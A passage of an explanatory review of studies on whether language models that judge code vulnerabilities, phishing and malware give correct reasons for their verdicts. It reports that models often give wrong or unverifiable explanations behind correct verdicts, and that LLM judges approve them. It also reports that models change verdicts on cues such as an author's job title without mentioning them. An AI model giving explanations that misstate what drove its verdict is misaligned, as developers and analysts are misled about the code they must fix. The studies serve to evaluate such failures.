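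The test used only the 114 vulnerabilities that people had checked. It included the vulnerable and patched versions of the code for each, making 228 samples. Ten models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, judged every sample under two prompts. One prompt contained the code and its surrounding context, and the other also named the type of defect to look for.

GPT-5 then compared the cause given in each of the 4,560 answers with the reference. It rejected causes that identified the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential link, or were not specific to the code.

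GPT-5 rejected the stated cause in 725 (30.3%) of the 2,394 correct verdicts. The share was 34.6% with the plain prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the defect type. The problem also occurred in strong models such as Grok 4, whose share was 30.5% with the plain prompt.

The researchers checked 400 of the judge's decisions and found that 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were wrong. If its error rates were the same on the correct verdicts, the true share would be about 29%, so correcting for these errors hardly changes the result.

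The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, 52.5% of all their answers, which is barely better than guessing when half the samples are vulnerable. Many of the correct verdicts were therefore probably lucky, and a lucky verdict will often come with a wrong reason.

The 30.3% also combines correct verdicts on vulnerable functions with correct verdicts on patched ones. Only 2,280 answers concerned vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct answers must include some where a model rightly called a patched function safe. The share could be quite different for vulnerable functions alone, where a developer needs to know the cause. It was far higher for one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B. With the plain prompt, that model flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct flags had a wrong cause.

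A stricter test requires a model's reasoning to pass on both the vulnerable and the patched version of each function. Every model's reasoning did so in fewer than 30% of pairs.

### What the models get wrong

By reading the 400 sampled answers, Lu and colleagues identified 12 kinds of mistake, which fall into four groups:

- The model looks at the wrong part of the code.
- It misreads the code, for example by losing track of a value or misjudging which branch will run.
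- Its logic is faulty. It may ignore evidence against its conclusion, mistake a superficial feature for the cause, assume something false about the program's surroundings, or contradict itself.
- It invents variables or functions, imagines a far-fetched attack, or pads the answer with general remarks.

GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 rejected causes into these categories, and its sorting agreed with the researchers' with a kappa of 0.72. Misreading the code and faulty logic were the most common groups for every model. Ignoring contrary evidence accounted for 109 of DeepSeek-V3's mistakes. A typical case would be a warning that a text may be too long for its buffer (the memory set aside for it) when an earlier line has already checked the length.

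The models invented code less often than they misunderstood real code, which limits the usefulness of simple checks. Software can easily detect a reference to a variable that does not exist, but it is much harder to detect that a model has quoted real code and misunderstood it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with `sprintf`.

The reasons were also sensitive to code changes that should not matter. Lu and colleagues took 100 small test programs, renamed variables, added code that never runs, and made other changes that left the defect intact. They scored the models with a reasoning F1 score, which counts a vulnerable function as found only if the model also names the right cause. With the plain prompt, the average score fell by 26.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69.1% to 22.9%.

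Some of that fall may have happened because the models lost hints that no real program would contain. The researchers also removed giveaways such as comments that read "FLAW", but they do not make clear whether the original programs in the comparison still contained them.

### Training a model to link its steps

In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a model can make a claim without saying what supports it. Lu and colleagues' method, DAGVul, addresses this by requiring the model to name the earlier steps that each step depends on. "DAG" stands for "directed acyclic graph", a set of points joined by one-way links that never form a loop.

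The first steps may contain only facts from the code, such as "the buffer holds 64 bytes". Later steps are conclusions drawn from those facts, such as "the copied text can be longer than the buffer". The last step is the conclusion that either the vulnerability is real or a check in the code prevents it.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples, 8,157 in all, and a small model learned to imitate them. A second stage of training then used this reward:

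reward = w₁ × (whether every chain of steps reaches a conclusion) + w₂ × (whether the conclusion matches the reference)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two parts. A fixed rule checks the first part, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the second.

The final test used 114 samples from projects' code changes that did not appear in the training data. These are the results for Qwen3 8B with the plain prompt, with the counts worked out from the published rates:

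| Version of Qwen3 8B | Vulnerable functions flagged for the right cause (of 57) | False alarms | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, ordinary reasoning | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
| Trained to imitate ordinary reasoning | 49 | 46 | 64.5% |
| DAGVul | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |

DAGVul nearly eliminated false alarms, but the trained model found fewer vulnerabilities than the untrained one. This trade would suit a team with too many false reports to handle, but a team worried about missing vulnerabilities might prefer the untrained model despite its lower score.

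When the prompt named the defect type, the gain was larger, from 63.9% to 77.5%. Lu and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.3% across all the comparisons. They also report that their best small model scored 78.9% with this prompt, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is so small, however, that this difference amounts to very few functions.

With the plain prompt, the linked format and the second stage of training each lowered Qwen3 8B's score when used alone. The model scored 65.7% with ordinary reasoning and no extra training, 60.4% when it was only told to link its steps, and 58.1% when the researchers applied the second stage to ordinary reasoning. When the prompt named the defect type, the linked format raised the score from 63.9% to 67.6%, and the second stage raised it to 67.3%. The full method scored highest with both prompts.

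An explanation can be false even when all its steps connect. The rule checks that the steps connect, and the judge evaluates the conclusion, but no part of the reward checks each intermediate step against the code.

### Checking the reasons against the code

Lu and colleagues' method needs a reference cause, which nobody has for newly written code. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, try to do without a reference cause by comparing a model's claims with the program.

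They began with a manual audit of newer models. Two security experts read the models' free-form explanations for 64 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable and a patched version. The defect was always a use-after-free, in which the program releases a piece of memory for reuse, then accesses it as if it still held the old data.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Right defect type named | Both versions flagged | Answers with unverifiable claims |
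|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 33% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 58% | 22% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy and its 49% false positive rate imply that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions, but it named the right defect type for only 16%. It therefore failed to name the right type for more than three quarters of the vulnerable functions it flagged.

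The unverifiable claims were mostly about code that the model was not given. Claude Sonnet 5 classified one Linux kernel function as safe, giving as its reason that the kernel always calls the function with valid data. That may be true, but the code provided was not enough to confirm it.

Some of the paper's prose does not match this table, which is the safer source. According to the text, models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58%. The text also puts the share of cited outside facts that were wrong at 55% to 61%. The table has only one such figure, 61% for Claude Sonnet 5, because the other models cited almost no outside facts. The table has no figure for the abstract's claim that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims.

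One of the supposedly wrong citations is also debatable. Claude Sonnet 5 cited a known vulnerability that Hu and colleagues describe as a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free. But reference-counting defects are a common cause of use-after-frees, because a program that miscounts how many users a piece of memory has may release it too early.

### How an old comment misled the model and its judge

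Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short function that deletes an entry from a cache, a store of recently used data. It works like this:

1. It calls `cache_remove`, which takes the entry out of an index but does not release its memory. An outdated comment beside the call says that it removes the entry.
2. It lowers a count of how many parts of the program are using the entry.
3. If the count reaches zero, it releases the entry's memory.
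4. It writes the entry's name to a log, although the memory that held the name is gone.

The use-after-free is in step 4. The model correctly reported a use-after-free but placed it in step 2, because it relied on the comment and treated the memory as already released in step 1. A language model that judged the explanation also relied on the comment and approved the explanation.

A developer who followed this explanation might swap the first two steps and leave the faulty log line in place. The model got both the verdict and the defect type right, so a test that checked only those two would have scored the explanation as fully correct.

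### Turning the explanation into a form

Hu and colleagues' system, VERA, has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. The record has four parts: the variables and memory operations involved, each change of state along each path through the code, an assessment of each defect type, and the verdict.

A piece of memory can be in one of three states: NULL (not yet assigned), ALLOC (in use) or FREED (released). This makes it possible to define defects exactly:

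- Use-after-free: the program accesses memory whose state is FREED.
- Double free: the program releases memory whose state is already FREED.
- Memory leak: the program can no longer reach memory whose state is still ALLOC.

In the cache example, the record has to state that `cache_remove` changes the entry from ALLOC to FREED. Software can then look for an operation that releases the entry and find that `cache_remove` has none. VERA looks for eight kinds of failure:

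| Failure | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | The record omits a relevant variable or memory operation | Fixed rules |
| Outside assumption | It relies on a comment to say what a function does | Language model |
| Wrong change of state | It marks memory as released where nothing releases it | Fixed rules |
| Missed alias | Two variables refer to the same memory, but the record marks only one as released | Language model |
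| Incomplete trace | It skips a step that releases memory | Fixed rules |
| Invented path | It refers to a route through the code that it never declared | Fixed rules |
| Dead code | It relies on lines that can never run | Fixed rules |
| Inconsistent verdict | It identifies a defect but concludes that the code is safe | Both |

The fixed rules always give the same result for the same record, and an analyst can see which claim failed. But they can cover only what software can establish from a fragment of code. Hu and colleagues relied entirely on a language model for two checks, whose questions they could not reduce to fixed rules.

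The researchers tested the checks with mutation testing, a technique from software engineering. They took records without serious errors, inserted one known error into each, such as a deleted step or a reversed verdict, and recorded whether the right check detected it.

The rules for paths and state changes, and the check for inconsistent verdicts, caught every error of their kind with almost no false reports. The rules for scope caught 53% to 68%, depending on the type of defect, and those for incomplete traces caught 59% to 71%. The text gives 91.5% for incomplete traces, which again does not match the table. The check for outside assumptions caught only 20% to 47% when GPT-4.1 performed it.

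Language models that checked all eight points themselves were less dependable. GPT-4.1 caught between none and half of the wrong state changes, depending on the defect. Mistral Large caught nearly everything, but on some checks it also reported nonexistent errors in up to 26% of cases.

This test somewhat favours fixed rules. If the inserted error is a reference to an undeclared path, a rule that compares path numbers is almost certain to catch it. Hu and colleagues respond that the inserted errors resemble real ones. They had three language models list the errors in 3,000 unaltered records, and all but 21 of the 41,365 listed errors fitted the eight categories. This shows that the categories are realistic, but natural errors within them may still be harder to catch than inserted ones.

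### What free-form judges missed

Hu and colleagues found that a language model judging free-form explanations missed 87% of the errors that VERA's fixed rules detected in records from six models. The biggest difference was in inconsistent verdicts, which VERA found in 65% of cases and the language model judge found in almost none. In one record, a variable was set to NULL and used in the next step, which is a defect, but the model marked the relevant safety rule as satisfied. The judge wrote that the analysis correctly described the bug.

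The 87% is an imperfect measure of how often judges fail, because it is calculated as if every error VERA reports were real. Also, the free-form judge normally read an ordinary explanation while VERA read the completed form, and a model may make mistakes in filling in a form that it would not make in prose.

The counts of how often VERA and the judges agreed also imply figures lower than 87%. By those counts, the judges missed between about 59% and 78% of the records in which VERA found an error. The 87% may be a share of individual errors rather than of records.

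By those counts, VERA found at least one error in roughly nine out of ten records. These errors were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. In each group, 39% of records had a wrong change of state and 31% had an incomplete trace. Correct verdicts were inconsistent slightly more often than wrong ones (64% against 59%).

These results are a reason not to use VERA to filter out bad reports, which Hu and colleagues suggest analysts could do. An analyst who discarded every report with an error would lose nearly all the reports, both right and wrong. VERA is better suited to showing a developer which claim to check before changing the code. Its error reports add very little to error verifiability.

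### Why the rates differ

The figures range from under a fifth to nine tenths, mostly because the researchers counted different things:

| Evidence | Code | Models | What counts as flawed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 114 vulnerabilities of 26 types, with patches | Ten, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | The cause does not match the reference | 30% of correct verdicts |
| Hu and colleagues, manual audit | 64 use-after-free pairs | Four newer models | The answer makes claims that the code cannot confirm | 19% to 34% of all answers |
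| Hu and colleagues, VERA | Pairs with five types of memory and resource defects | Six | The structured record fails at least one check | Roughly 90% of all records |

An explanation fails VERA if it contains a single careless step, even if the model found the right cause. Lu and colleagues' judge accepted explanations with such slips as long as the final cause was right. But their test would reject an explanation that is accurate throughout if it describes a different, unreported defect.

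This also explains why two studies seem to disagree about wrong verdicts. Hu and colleagues found about as many errors behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones. In Lu and colleagues' data, the judge rejected 30% of the causes behind correct verdicts but 98% of those behind wrong ones (2,121 of 2,166). Much of that difference follows from the definition, because the reference already contains the answer and a model that calls a vulnerable function safe has not named its cause.

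### When the model sees too little of the program

Models may give some wrong reasons because the test leaves out code they need. A function often depends on code elsewhere, and a model given only the function has to guess what that code does. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that tests without this context underestimate the models.

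Their example is a function that collects a message in pieces of up to 12 characters and tracks the total length in a variable that cannot count past about 65,000. If the message is longer, the count overflows, the function reserves too little memory, and it writes past the end. GPT-4o classified the function as vulnerable, but the reason it gave was that the code doesn't check whether the incoming piece has at least 12 characters. In the real program, the piece always does. GPT-4o did not have that information, so the objection was reasonable even though it missed the actual defect.

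Missing context can also make the verdict wrong. The patched function requests memory through a helper, and GPT-4o predicted that the function would fail if the helper returned nothing. But the helper shuts the program down instead of returning nothing, so this failure cannot occur. GPT-4o had not received the helper's code.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 pairs of functions. Given only the function, most models were right about whether it was vulnerable 50% to 55% of the time. Given the surrounding code as well, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 67% of the time, even though in this test an answer on a vulnerable function counted as right only if it also gave the right cause.

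The extra code does not explain all of the improvement. The new prompts also marked the statements related to the vulnerability and told the model to focus on them, which is possible only when the vulnerability is already known. The scoring changed too. When a model flagged a patched function for an unrelated reason, the researchers told it to disregard that reason and try again, up to four times.

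The models also made many mistakes when they had the relevant context. Li and colleagues examined 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged as vulnerable and a model without special training in reasoning did not. DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the patch in only 2 of them. In the other 19 it identified the patch but judged it inadequate, and in 6 of those it first reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. Lu and colleagues also supplied the code that calls each function, along with the relevant data types and shared variables, but the models still gave the wrong cause for 30% of their correct verdicts.

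Missing context seems to matter most for defects that depend on what the program does later. Confirming that a program never releases a resource requires following every path to its end, and some paths continue outside the function. For this type of defect, the models in Hu and colleagues' study flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions and 73% of the safe ones. The models also recorded operations that the code did not contain.

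An obvious remedy is to let the model look up the missing code. Lu and colleagues ran an exploratory test of two coding assistants that could search the whole project. With the plain prompt, Claude Code had a reasoning F1 score of 78.5% and Codex had 81.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at most 74.6% with the same prompt but without being able to search the project. The assistants may have used stronger models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

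### When the wording around the code decides the verdict

Too much context can be a problem as well. Automated code reviewers often receive the author's name, a description of the change and the results of earlier scans. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code the same and varied this kind of information for eight models. Each variation had a reassuring and an alarming version:

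- The author was either a principal security engineer who used to work in Google's well-known Project Zero team, or a newly hired junior developer.
- The prompt stressed either that recognising safe code prevents delays, or that missing vulnerable code could lead to a security breach.
- An earlier automated analysis had marked the code either SAFE or VULNERABLE.

The table shows how many percentage points higher recall was with the alarming version, on 435 vulnerable functions in C and C++:

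| Model | Author | Stated consequences | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was the senior engineer, and 15 others only when the author was the junior developer. These differences mostly cancel out, so the author appears to have little effect on average.

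With these shifts, the models called code vulnerable more often but became no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The false positive rate rose almost exactly as much as recall (the slope of the line relating them was 0.994). One could defend some of the shifts, since a new developer's code may well deserve a closer look, but a closer look should reveal more real defects without producing more false alarms.

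GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under a neutral prompt and when the prompt described the author as a junior developer, but vulnerable when it described the author as the senior engineer. The model's explanation identified the real defect in two of the nine cases, was partly right in two, and was clearly wrong in five. In one case, the model reported a memory problem that did not exist, when the real defect was that certain input could crash the program. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the instructions limited each explanation to ten words.

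These experiments resemble the planted-cue tests of faithfulness. The researchers know that the author's job title changed the verdict, but the model's explanation is about memory. They did not test whether the model would have mentioned the author in a longer explanation.

Less is known about the effect of comments inside the code. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models resisted comments that attackers had written to deceive them. The outdated comment in the cache example was not meant to deceive, but it misled both the model and the judge. One example cannot show how often this happens, but a developer can test for it by deleting the comments and asking again. If the verdict or the stated cause changes, the model was relying at least partly on the comments.

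## Does the evidence support the reasons given for phishing, malware and alert verdicts?

To check a model's reasons for a phishing, malware or alert verdict, a researcher has to compare them with the message, the app's code or the network's logs. Each of these sources can confirm or refute some of the model's claims but not others. There is no patch to compare the reasons with, as there is when a model calls code vulnerable.

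Few phishing researchers have compared models' reasons with the evidence. Most have scored explanations for consistency, style or overall quality, which doesn't require opening a link. Malware researchers have traced reasons to individual functions in an app. Models usually recognised the malware, but the evidence they cited matched little of what human experts had reported.

### Consistent explanations for wrong verdicts

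A phishing detector usually receives an email's sender, subject and body, or a website's address, appearance and code. A checker can confirm some reasons from this material alone, such as that the sender's address doesn't belong to the bank named in the message.

Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, did not check reasons in this way. They used CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that drive a label with those that drive its explanation. The test covered 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones:

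| Model | Phishing caught (of 20) | Legitimate emails accepted (of 20) | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 | 20 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 20 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 16 | 19 | 0.123 | 0.192 |

The two Llama models had nearly perfect scores but missed most of the phishing. WizardLM caught at least twice as much, though its scores were just above zero.

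One of the emails was a fake customer survey from Chase Bank. Llama 2 classified it as legitimate. Its explanation was that the email carried the bank's name and linked to a secure website. Llama 3 and WizardLM classified it as phishing, citing a sender's address that was not Chase's. The CC-SHAP scores were 0.991 for Llama 2, 0.900 for Llama 3 and 0.285 for WizardLM. The only wrong verdict had the highest score, though an analyst could have rejected it by glancing at the sender's address.

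The study by Kuikel and colleagues shows that a high CC-SHAP score is no reason to believe a verdict, but it doesn't show that consistency makes a detector worse. It tested only three models, two of them from the same family. When the researchers trained versions of all three on 5,000 emails, the order reversed, with Llama 3 reaching an accuracy of 93.3% on validation emails and WizardLM only 83.7%. But they ran CC-SHAP on the untrained versions, so nobody knows whether the Llama models kept their high scores as they improved.

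### Who rated the explanations, and how many?

*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) describes a tool that classifies web pages as malicious or harmless using a small language model on the user's computer. The model receives a list of suspicious features in the page's scripts, a record of what the page did when it ran in an isolated frame, and the visible text. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless pages, the best local model, with 8 billion parameters, classified 92% correctly.

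A security expert rated 90% of the sampled explanations "correct and sufficient", 8% partly correct or vague, and about 2% incorrect or partly invented. This is some evidence that the reasons were right, but only one expert rated them, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed. Cohen also doesn't report how many explanations the expert rated. If it was 50, the 2% was a single explanation, and the 95% confidence interval for the 90% would run from about 78% to 97%.

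The expert's criteria were also broad. An explanation had to identify the right kind of threat, mention the key evidence and make sense to a reader with moderate technical knowledge. The expert also checked for invented details. In one case, the model claimed that a page asked for credit card details when it did not. But a reader can easily miss a false detail in an explanation that gets the main point right.

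Some of the reasons in Cohen's own examples seem to lack support. The tool correctly flagged a fake Microsoft login page hosted on a Google service, but one of its reasons was that the address contained multiple hyphens, and the printed address contains only one. Another reason was that the domain did not match the "expected brand", but the tool gave that brand as the attackers' misspelt imitation, not Microsoft. For a fake Facebook page, Cohen says the explanation identified data theft and a hidden frame, but neither is among the six reasons printed in the paper.

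Some true reasons do little to support the verdict. The Facebook explanation, for example, cited missing security settings, but the tool also found minor security weaknesses in 20 of the 100 harmless pages.

A stricter test was possible because the tool recorded every page's network requests. Software could have checked each claim that a page "sends the entered credentials to a remote server" against that record.

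### The reasons given for wrong verdicts on websites

Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested six models on 19,131 phishing sites and 243 legitimate ones. Each model received a site's address, a screenshot and a simplified version of its code, and classified the site as "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain". GPT 4.1 correctly labelled 93.9% of the phishing sites. It labelled 2.9% of the legitimate sites "phishing" and another 22.2% "uncertain".

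To find out why the models failed, Ji and Kim collected up to 100 missed phishing sites per model and all the false alarms. Gemini, one of the models in the test, summarised the explanations and sorted the reasons into groups. An explanation could fall into several:

| Model | Missed phishing: no warning signs | Missed phishing: signs of trust | False alarms | False alarms citing a request for data | False alarms citing a suspicious address |
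|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 100% | 63% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 76% | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Llama | 95% | 83% | 16 | 14 | 13 |

"No warning signs" is hardly a reason, since it restates the verdict. Readers can't tell from it whether the model overlooked a sign, misread it or never received it. Reasons that cite signs of trust are more specific, but phishing sites copy those signs from the real sites.

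The false alarms are more informative, although there were few of them. When a model cites a request for data, the page usually does make one, but a genuine bank's login page also asks for a password. A suspicious address is a better reason in one respect, because a reader can look up who owns the domain. For the sites wrongly flagged here, the lookup would show that the address was genuine and the verdict probably wrong.

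Ji and Kim go too far in treating the stated reasons as the causes of the errors. They did not test whether removing a cited feature would change the verdict, and planted-cue tests have shown that models can leave out of their explanations what changed their answer. Their statistics describe what the models wrote, as summarised by another model or, for Gemini, by the same one.

Ji and Kim simplified the pages' code to fit the models' input limits, removing scripts and elements related to external links and shortening the longest pages. They suspect that this made some pages look inconsistent, which then became a reason for suspicion. Such a reason can accurately describe the model's input but not the website, so an analyst needs both to check it.

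They also asked the models to name the brand that each phishing site imitated, and treated a correct answer as a sign of a good explanation. GPT 4.1 named the brand correctly for 94.0% of screenshots. Naming the brand is useful because a reader can then check whether that company owns the domain. The brand alone doesn't show whether a site is phishing, since the company's real site displays it too.

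More evidence did not always help the models name the brand. When Ji and Kim gave Llama the URL as well as the screenshot, its success rate fell from 89.3% to 63.5%. URLs often contain irrelevant or misleading text, which an attacker can choose.

### Why fluent and readable explanations can be false

Phishing explanations have no reference answers to check them against. In *MultiPhishGuard*, Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation and measure writing quality instead. Their system uses separate copies of GPT-4o to examine an email's text, links and metadata, such as the sender's authentication records. Each copy gives a verdict, a confidence score and reasons. Another copy merges the reasons into a short, plain-language explanation.

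The system labelled 97.9% of 3,979 emails correctly. Its explanations also did better than those of a model that reasoned step by step without the separate agents:

| Measure | MultiPhishGuard | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 25 | 47 |
| Topic coherence | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Flesch reading ease | 41 | 21 |

None of these measures takes the email into account. The Flesch score, for instance, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

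Flesch reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Here are two possible statements about Dana's email:

> The link opens the right payroll site.

> The link opens the wrong payroll site.

Both have seven words and nine syllables, so both score 91. One of them would lead Dana to hand over her bank details.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A false reason that uses a stock phrase about spelling mistakes may therefore score better than a true one that cites an unfamiliar domain such as northfield-pay-verify. Topic coherence measures how well the words in a text belong together, so a malware verdict that cites an invented macro can still score well, because macros are closely associated with malware.

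Xue and colleagues also asked a cybersecurity expert to write reasons for some of the phishing emails. This is a better idea because the expert read the emails, but the researchers again used software to compare the expert's text with the system's. One measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. The system scored 0.59, but the two contradictory statements about Dana's link would score 0.86 because they share six of their seven words. The other measure, cosine similarity, compares numerical representations of the texts. The system scored 0.82, but two texts can also score high on this measure without making the same claims.

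The expert saw only phishing emails, but nearly all the system's mistakes were on legitimate ones. The published rates correspond to 82 false alarms and 2 missed phishing emails. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about explanations for wrong verdicts.

The age of the emails raises doubts about the metadata reasons. The metadata agent's instructions mention DMARC, a standard for checking a sender's domain that dates from 2012, but the legitimate emails come from collections older than that. An explanation saying that one of these emails had passed a DMARC check would be false, and scoring the explanation for fluency would not reveal the error.

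Merging the reasons can also hide which of them counted. The system calculates its phishing score as a weighted sum of the three agents' probabilities, with weights that vary from email to email. For Dana's email, it might do this:

| Agent | Weight | Probability of phishing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Links | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Metadata | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

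The total is 0.87, nearly all of it from the link. But the published instructions for the merging step call for a summary of all three sets of reasons and do not mention the weights. The explanation could therefore be mostly about the urgent tone, and a reader would not learn that the tone had barely affected the verdict.

### Tracing malware verdicts to functions

Reasons for malware verdicts can be checked against more evidence, because the program that the model judged contains at least part of it. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, used this to build MalEval, a benchmark of 25 harmless Android apps and 230 malicious ones on which security companies had published detailed reports.

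An app contains thousands of functions, too many for most models to read at once. The procedure therefore reduces the code in steps:

1. Software finds the functions that the app can reach when it runs, on average about 2,600 per app.
2. The model summarises each function, taking into account the functions that call it and those it calls. It also scores how sensitive the function seems.
3. The model receives up to 300 of its own summaries, with the most sensitive first. It lists pieces of evidence and names the functions that support each one.
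4. It combines the evidence into behaviours, such as stealing private data, and gives a verdict and a category, such as spyware.

Each piece of evidence has an action, an asset and a target. For one spyware app, the model might write "send, call logs, attacker's server" and name the function that sends the logs. GPT-5 converted the experts' reports into the same form, and four researchers corrected 28 errors in the result.

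Zheng and colleagues can then compare the two lists. They score each pair like this:

match = 0.6 × (same action) + 0.3 × (same asset) + 0.1 × (same target)

A pair counts as a match if it scores 0.8 or above, so the action and the asset must agree but the target need not. If the model's evidence is that an app steals login details from a social network and the expert's is that it steals them from a bank, the pair scores 0.9 and the model's evidence counts as correct. This is lenient, because whether the app threatens someone's savings depends on the target.

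These are the results for seven models. The second column shows how far the cited functions supported the claims, according to three LLM judges:

| Model | Cited functions exist | Functions support the claims | Evidence matches the experts' (F1) | Malware still called malicious | Harmless apps cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 86.6% | 30.0% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5% | 87.5% | 26.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% |
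| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9% | 92.1% | 24.2% | 98.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.6% | 82.7% | 19.8% | 97.8% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.7% | 69.4% | 19.1% | 96.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 92.6% | 77.5% | 12.4% | 91.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 6.9% | 78.2% | 40.9% |

Most models recognised nearly all the malware, but even the best gave evidence that poorly matched the experts'. A high detection rate can also mean little on its own, since Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 98% of the malicious apps but also more than half of the harmless ones.

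The second and third columns show that the functions Gemini cited usually seemed to support its claims, but those claims seldom matched the experts'. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models understand individual functions but struggle to combine them into the right account of the attack.

Part of the gap may come from the 62 expert reports used as the reference, though. They describe malware families, and a single report often serves several apps. If an app collects location data but the report omits this, the model's true statement counts as an error. Studies of vulnerable code have the same problem with unreported defects. The second column has a different weakness, because the human check that Zheng and colleagues describe covered the judges' ratings of whole reports, not their decisions about whether a function supports a claim.

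They also removed the most sensitive tenth of the summaries and measured how far the evidence score fell. The score should fall if a model relies on the important code. Claude's score fell by 12.3 points and Llama's by only 1.4, which they interpret as a sign that Llama relies on general expectations about malware. But Llama's score was only 6.9 to begin with. Relative to their starting scores, Claude lost about 41% and Llama about 20%, a much smaller difference.

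### Where the malware explanations fail

Zheng and colleagues read 350 of the models' reports on 50 malicious apps and classified each faulty report by the first step that went wrong:

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The model reaches a plausible account but assigns the wrong category | 35.6% |
| It misses the decisive evidence | 34.5% |
| It finds the pieces but doesn't connect them into an attack | 23.6% |
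| It sees the evidence and misreads it | 3.7% |
| It infers malicious behaviour from ordinary code | 2.6% |

These shares correspond to 124, 120, 82, 13 and 9 of the 350 reports. They add up to 348, which would leave only 2 reports with no failure.

In one case of missing evidence, a banking app downloaded fake login pages and stole financial data. The model's report mentioned encryption and a hidden download, and labeled the app a "trojan", a broad category for malware that poses as something useful. Even if both observations were correct, an analyst who read the report would not learn that customers' bank accounts were at risk.

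One model misread the evidence about an app that displayed a fake Instagram login and sent the passwords to an attacker. It judged the app harmless because the app used well-known advertising and notification software. The app did contain that software, so a reader who checked the reason would have confirmed it.

Wrong categories deserve less weight than the other failures because the categories overlap. In the paper's examples, one app that steals bank login details has the reference label "trojan", and another that does much the same is labelled "banker". The best model had a category F1 of only 32.9%, but an analyst may not care much about the name if the report describes what the app does.

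The last failure is probably much more common than 2.6%. All 50 apps in the sample were malicious, so it could not contain the most obvious cases, in which a model accuses a harmless app, and the models failed to clear many harmless apps. Zheng and colleagues describe one such case separately. A model mistook a standard Android tool for scheduling background work for a channel to an attacker's server, and routine checks of the device for theft of private data.

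### When the verdict improves and the reasons do not

The models gave better verdicts when they also received the app's name, version, declared components and signing details. Gemini cleared 83% of the harmless apps, up from 48%, and Claude cleared all of them, up from 88%. But the match with the experts' evidence changed little or inconsistently, and removing the most sensitive functions had less effect than before.

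The extra information therefore seems to have influenced the verdict without improving the description of the code. An analyst reading the report would see a list of functions and might assume that the verdict was based on them, when it also depended heavily on the app's name or signature. Hints planted in exam questions have a similar effect. Using the name or signature may be sensible, since an app signed by a known company is more likely to be safe, but the report should mention it.

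Information about how functions connect had a clearer effect on the reasons. Without it, every model's evidence score fell, with Claude's dropping from 30.0% to 22.5%. DeepSeek-R1 also cited nonexistent functions more often, which lowered its score for citing real ones from 90.5% to 75.4%.

DeepSeek-R1 cleared 96% of the harmless apps when given the code itself, compared with 60% when given summaries, but it missed more malware. The code was so long that only 28% of the selected functions fitted into the input. Summaries may leave out the details that make a function look innocent, or the model may find less to be suspicious of when it sees less code, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

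### Reviewing each claim before it reaches the report

*Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers who had all worked on that benchmark, presents a system aimed at its main failures. The paper's example is an app that reads incoming text messages. One function puts the sender and the message into a request and queues it. Another part of the app later sends the request to a remote server. A search that follows direct calls between functions can stop at the queue, so it finds that the app reads the messages but misses that it steals them.

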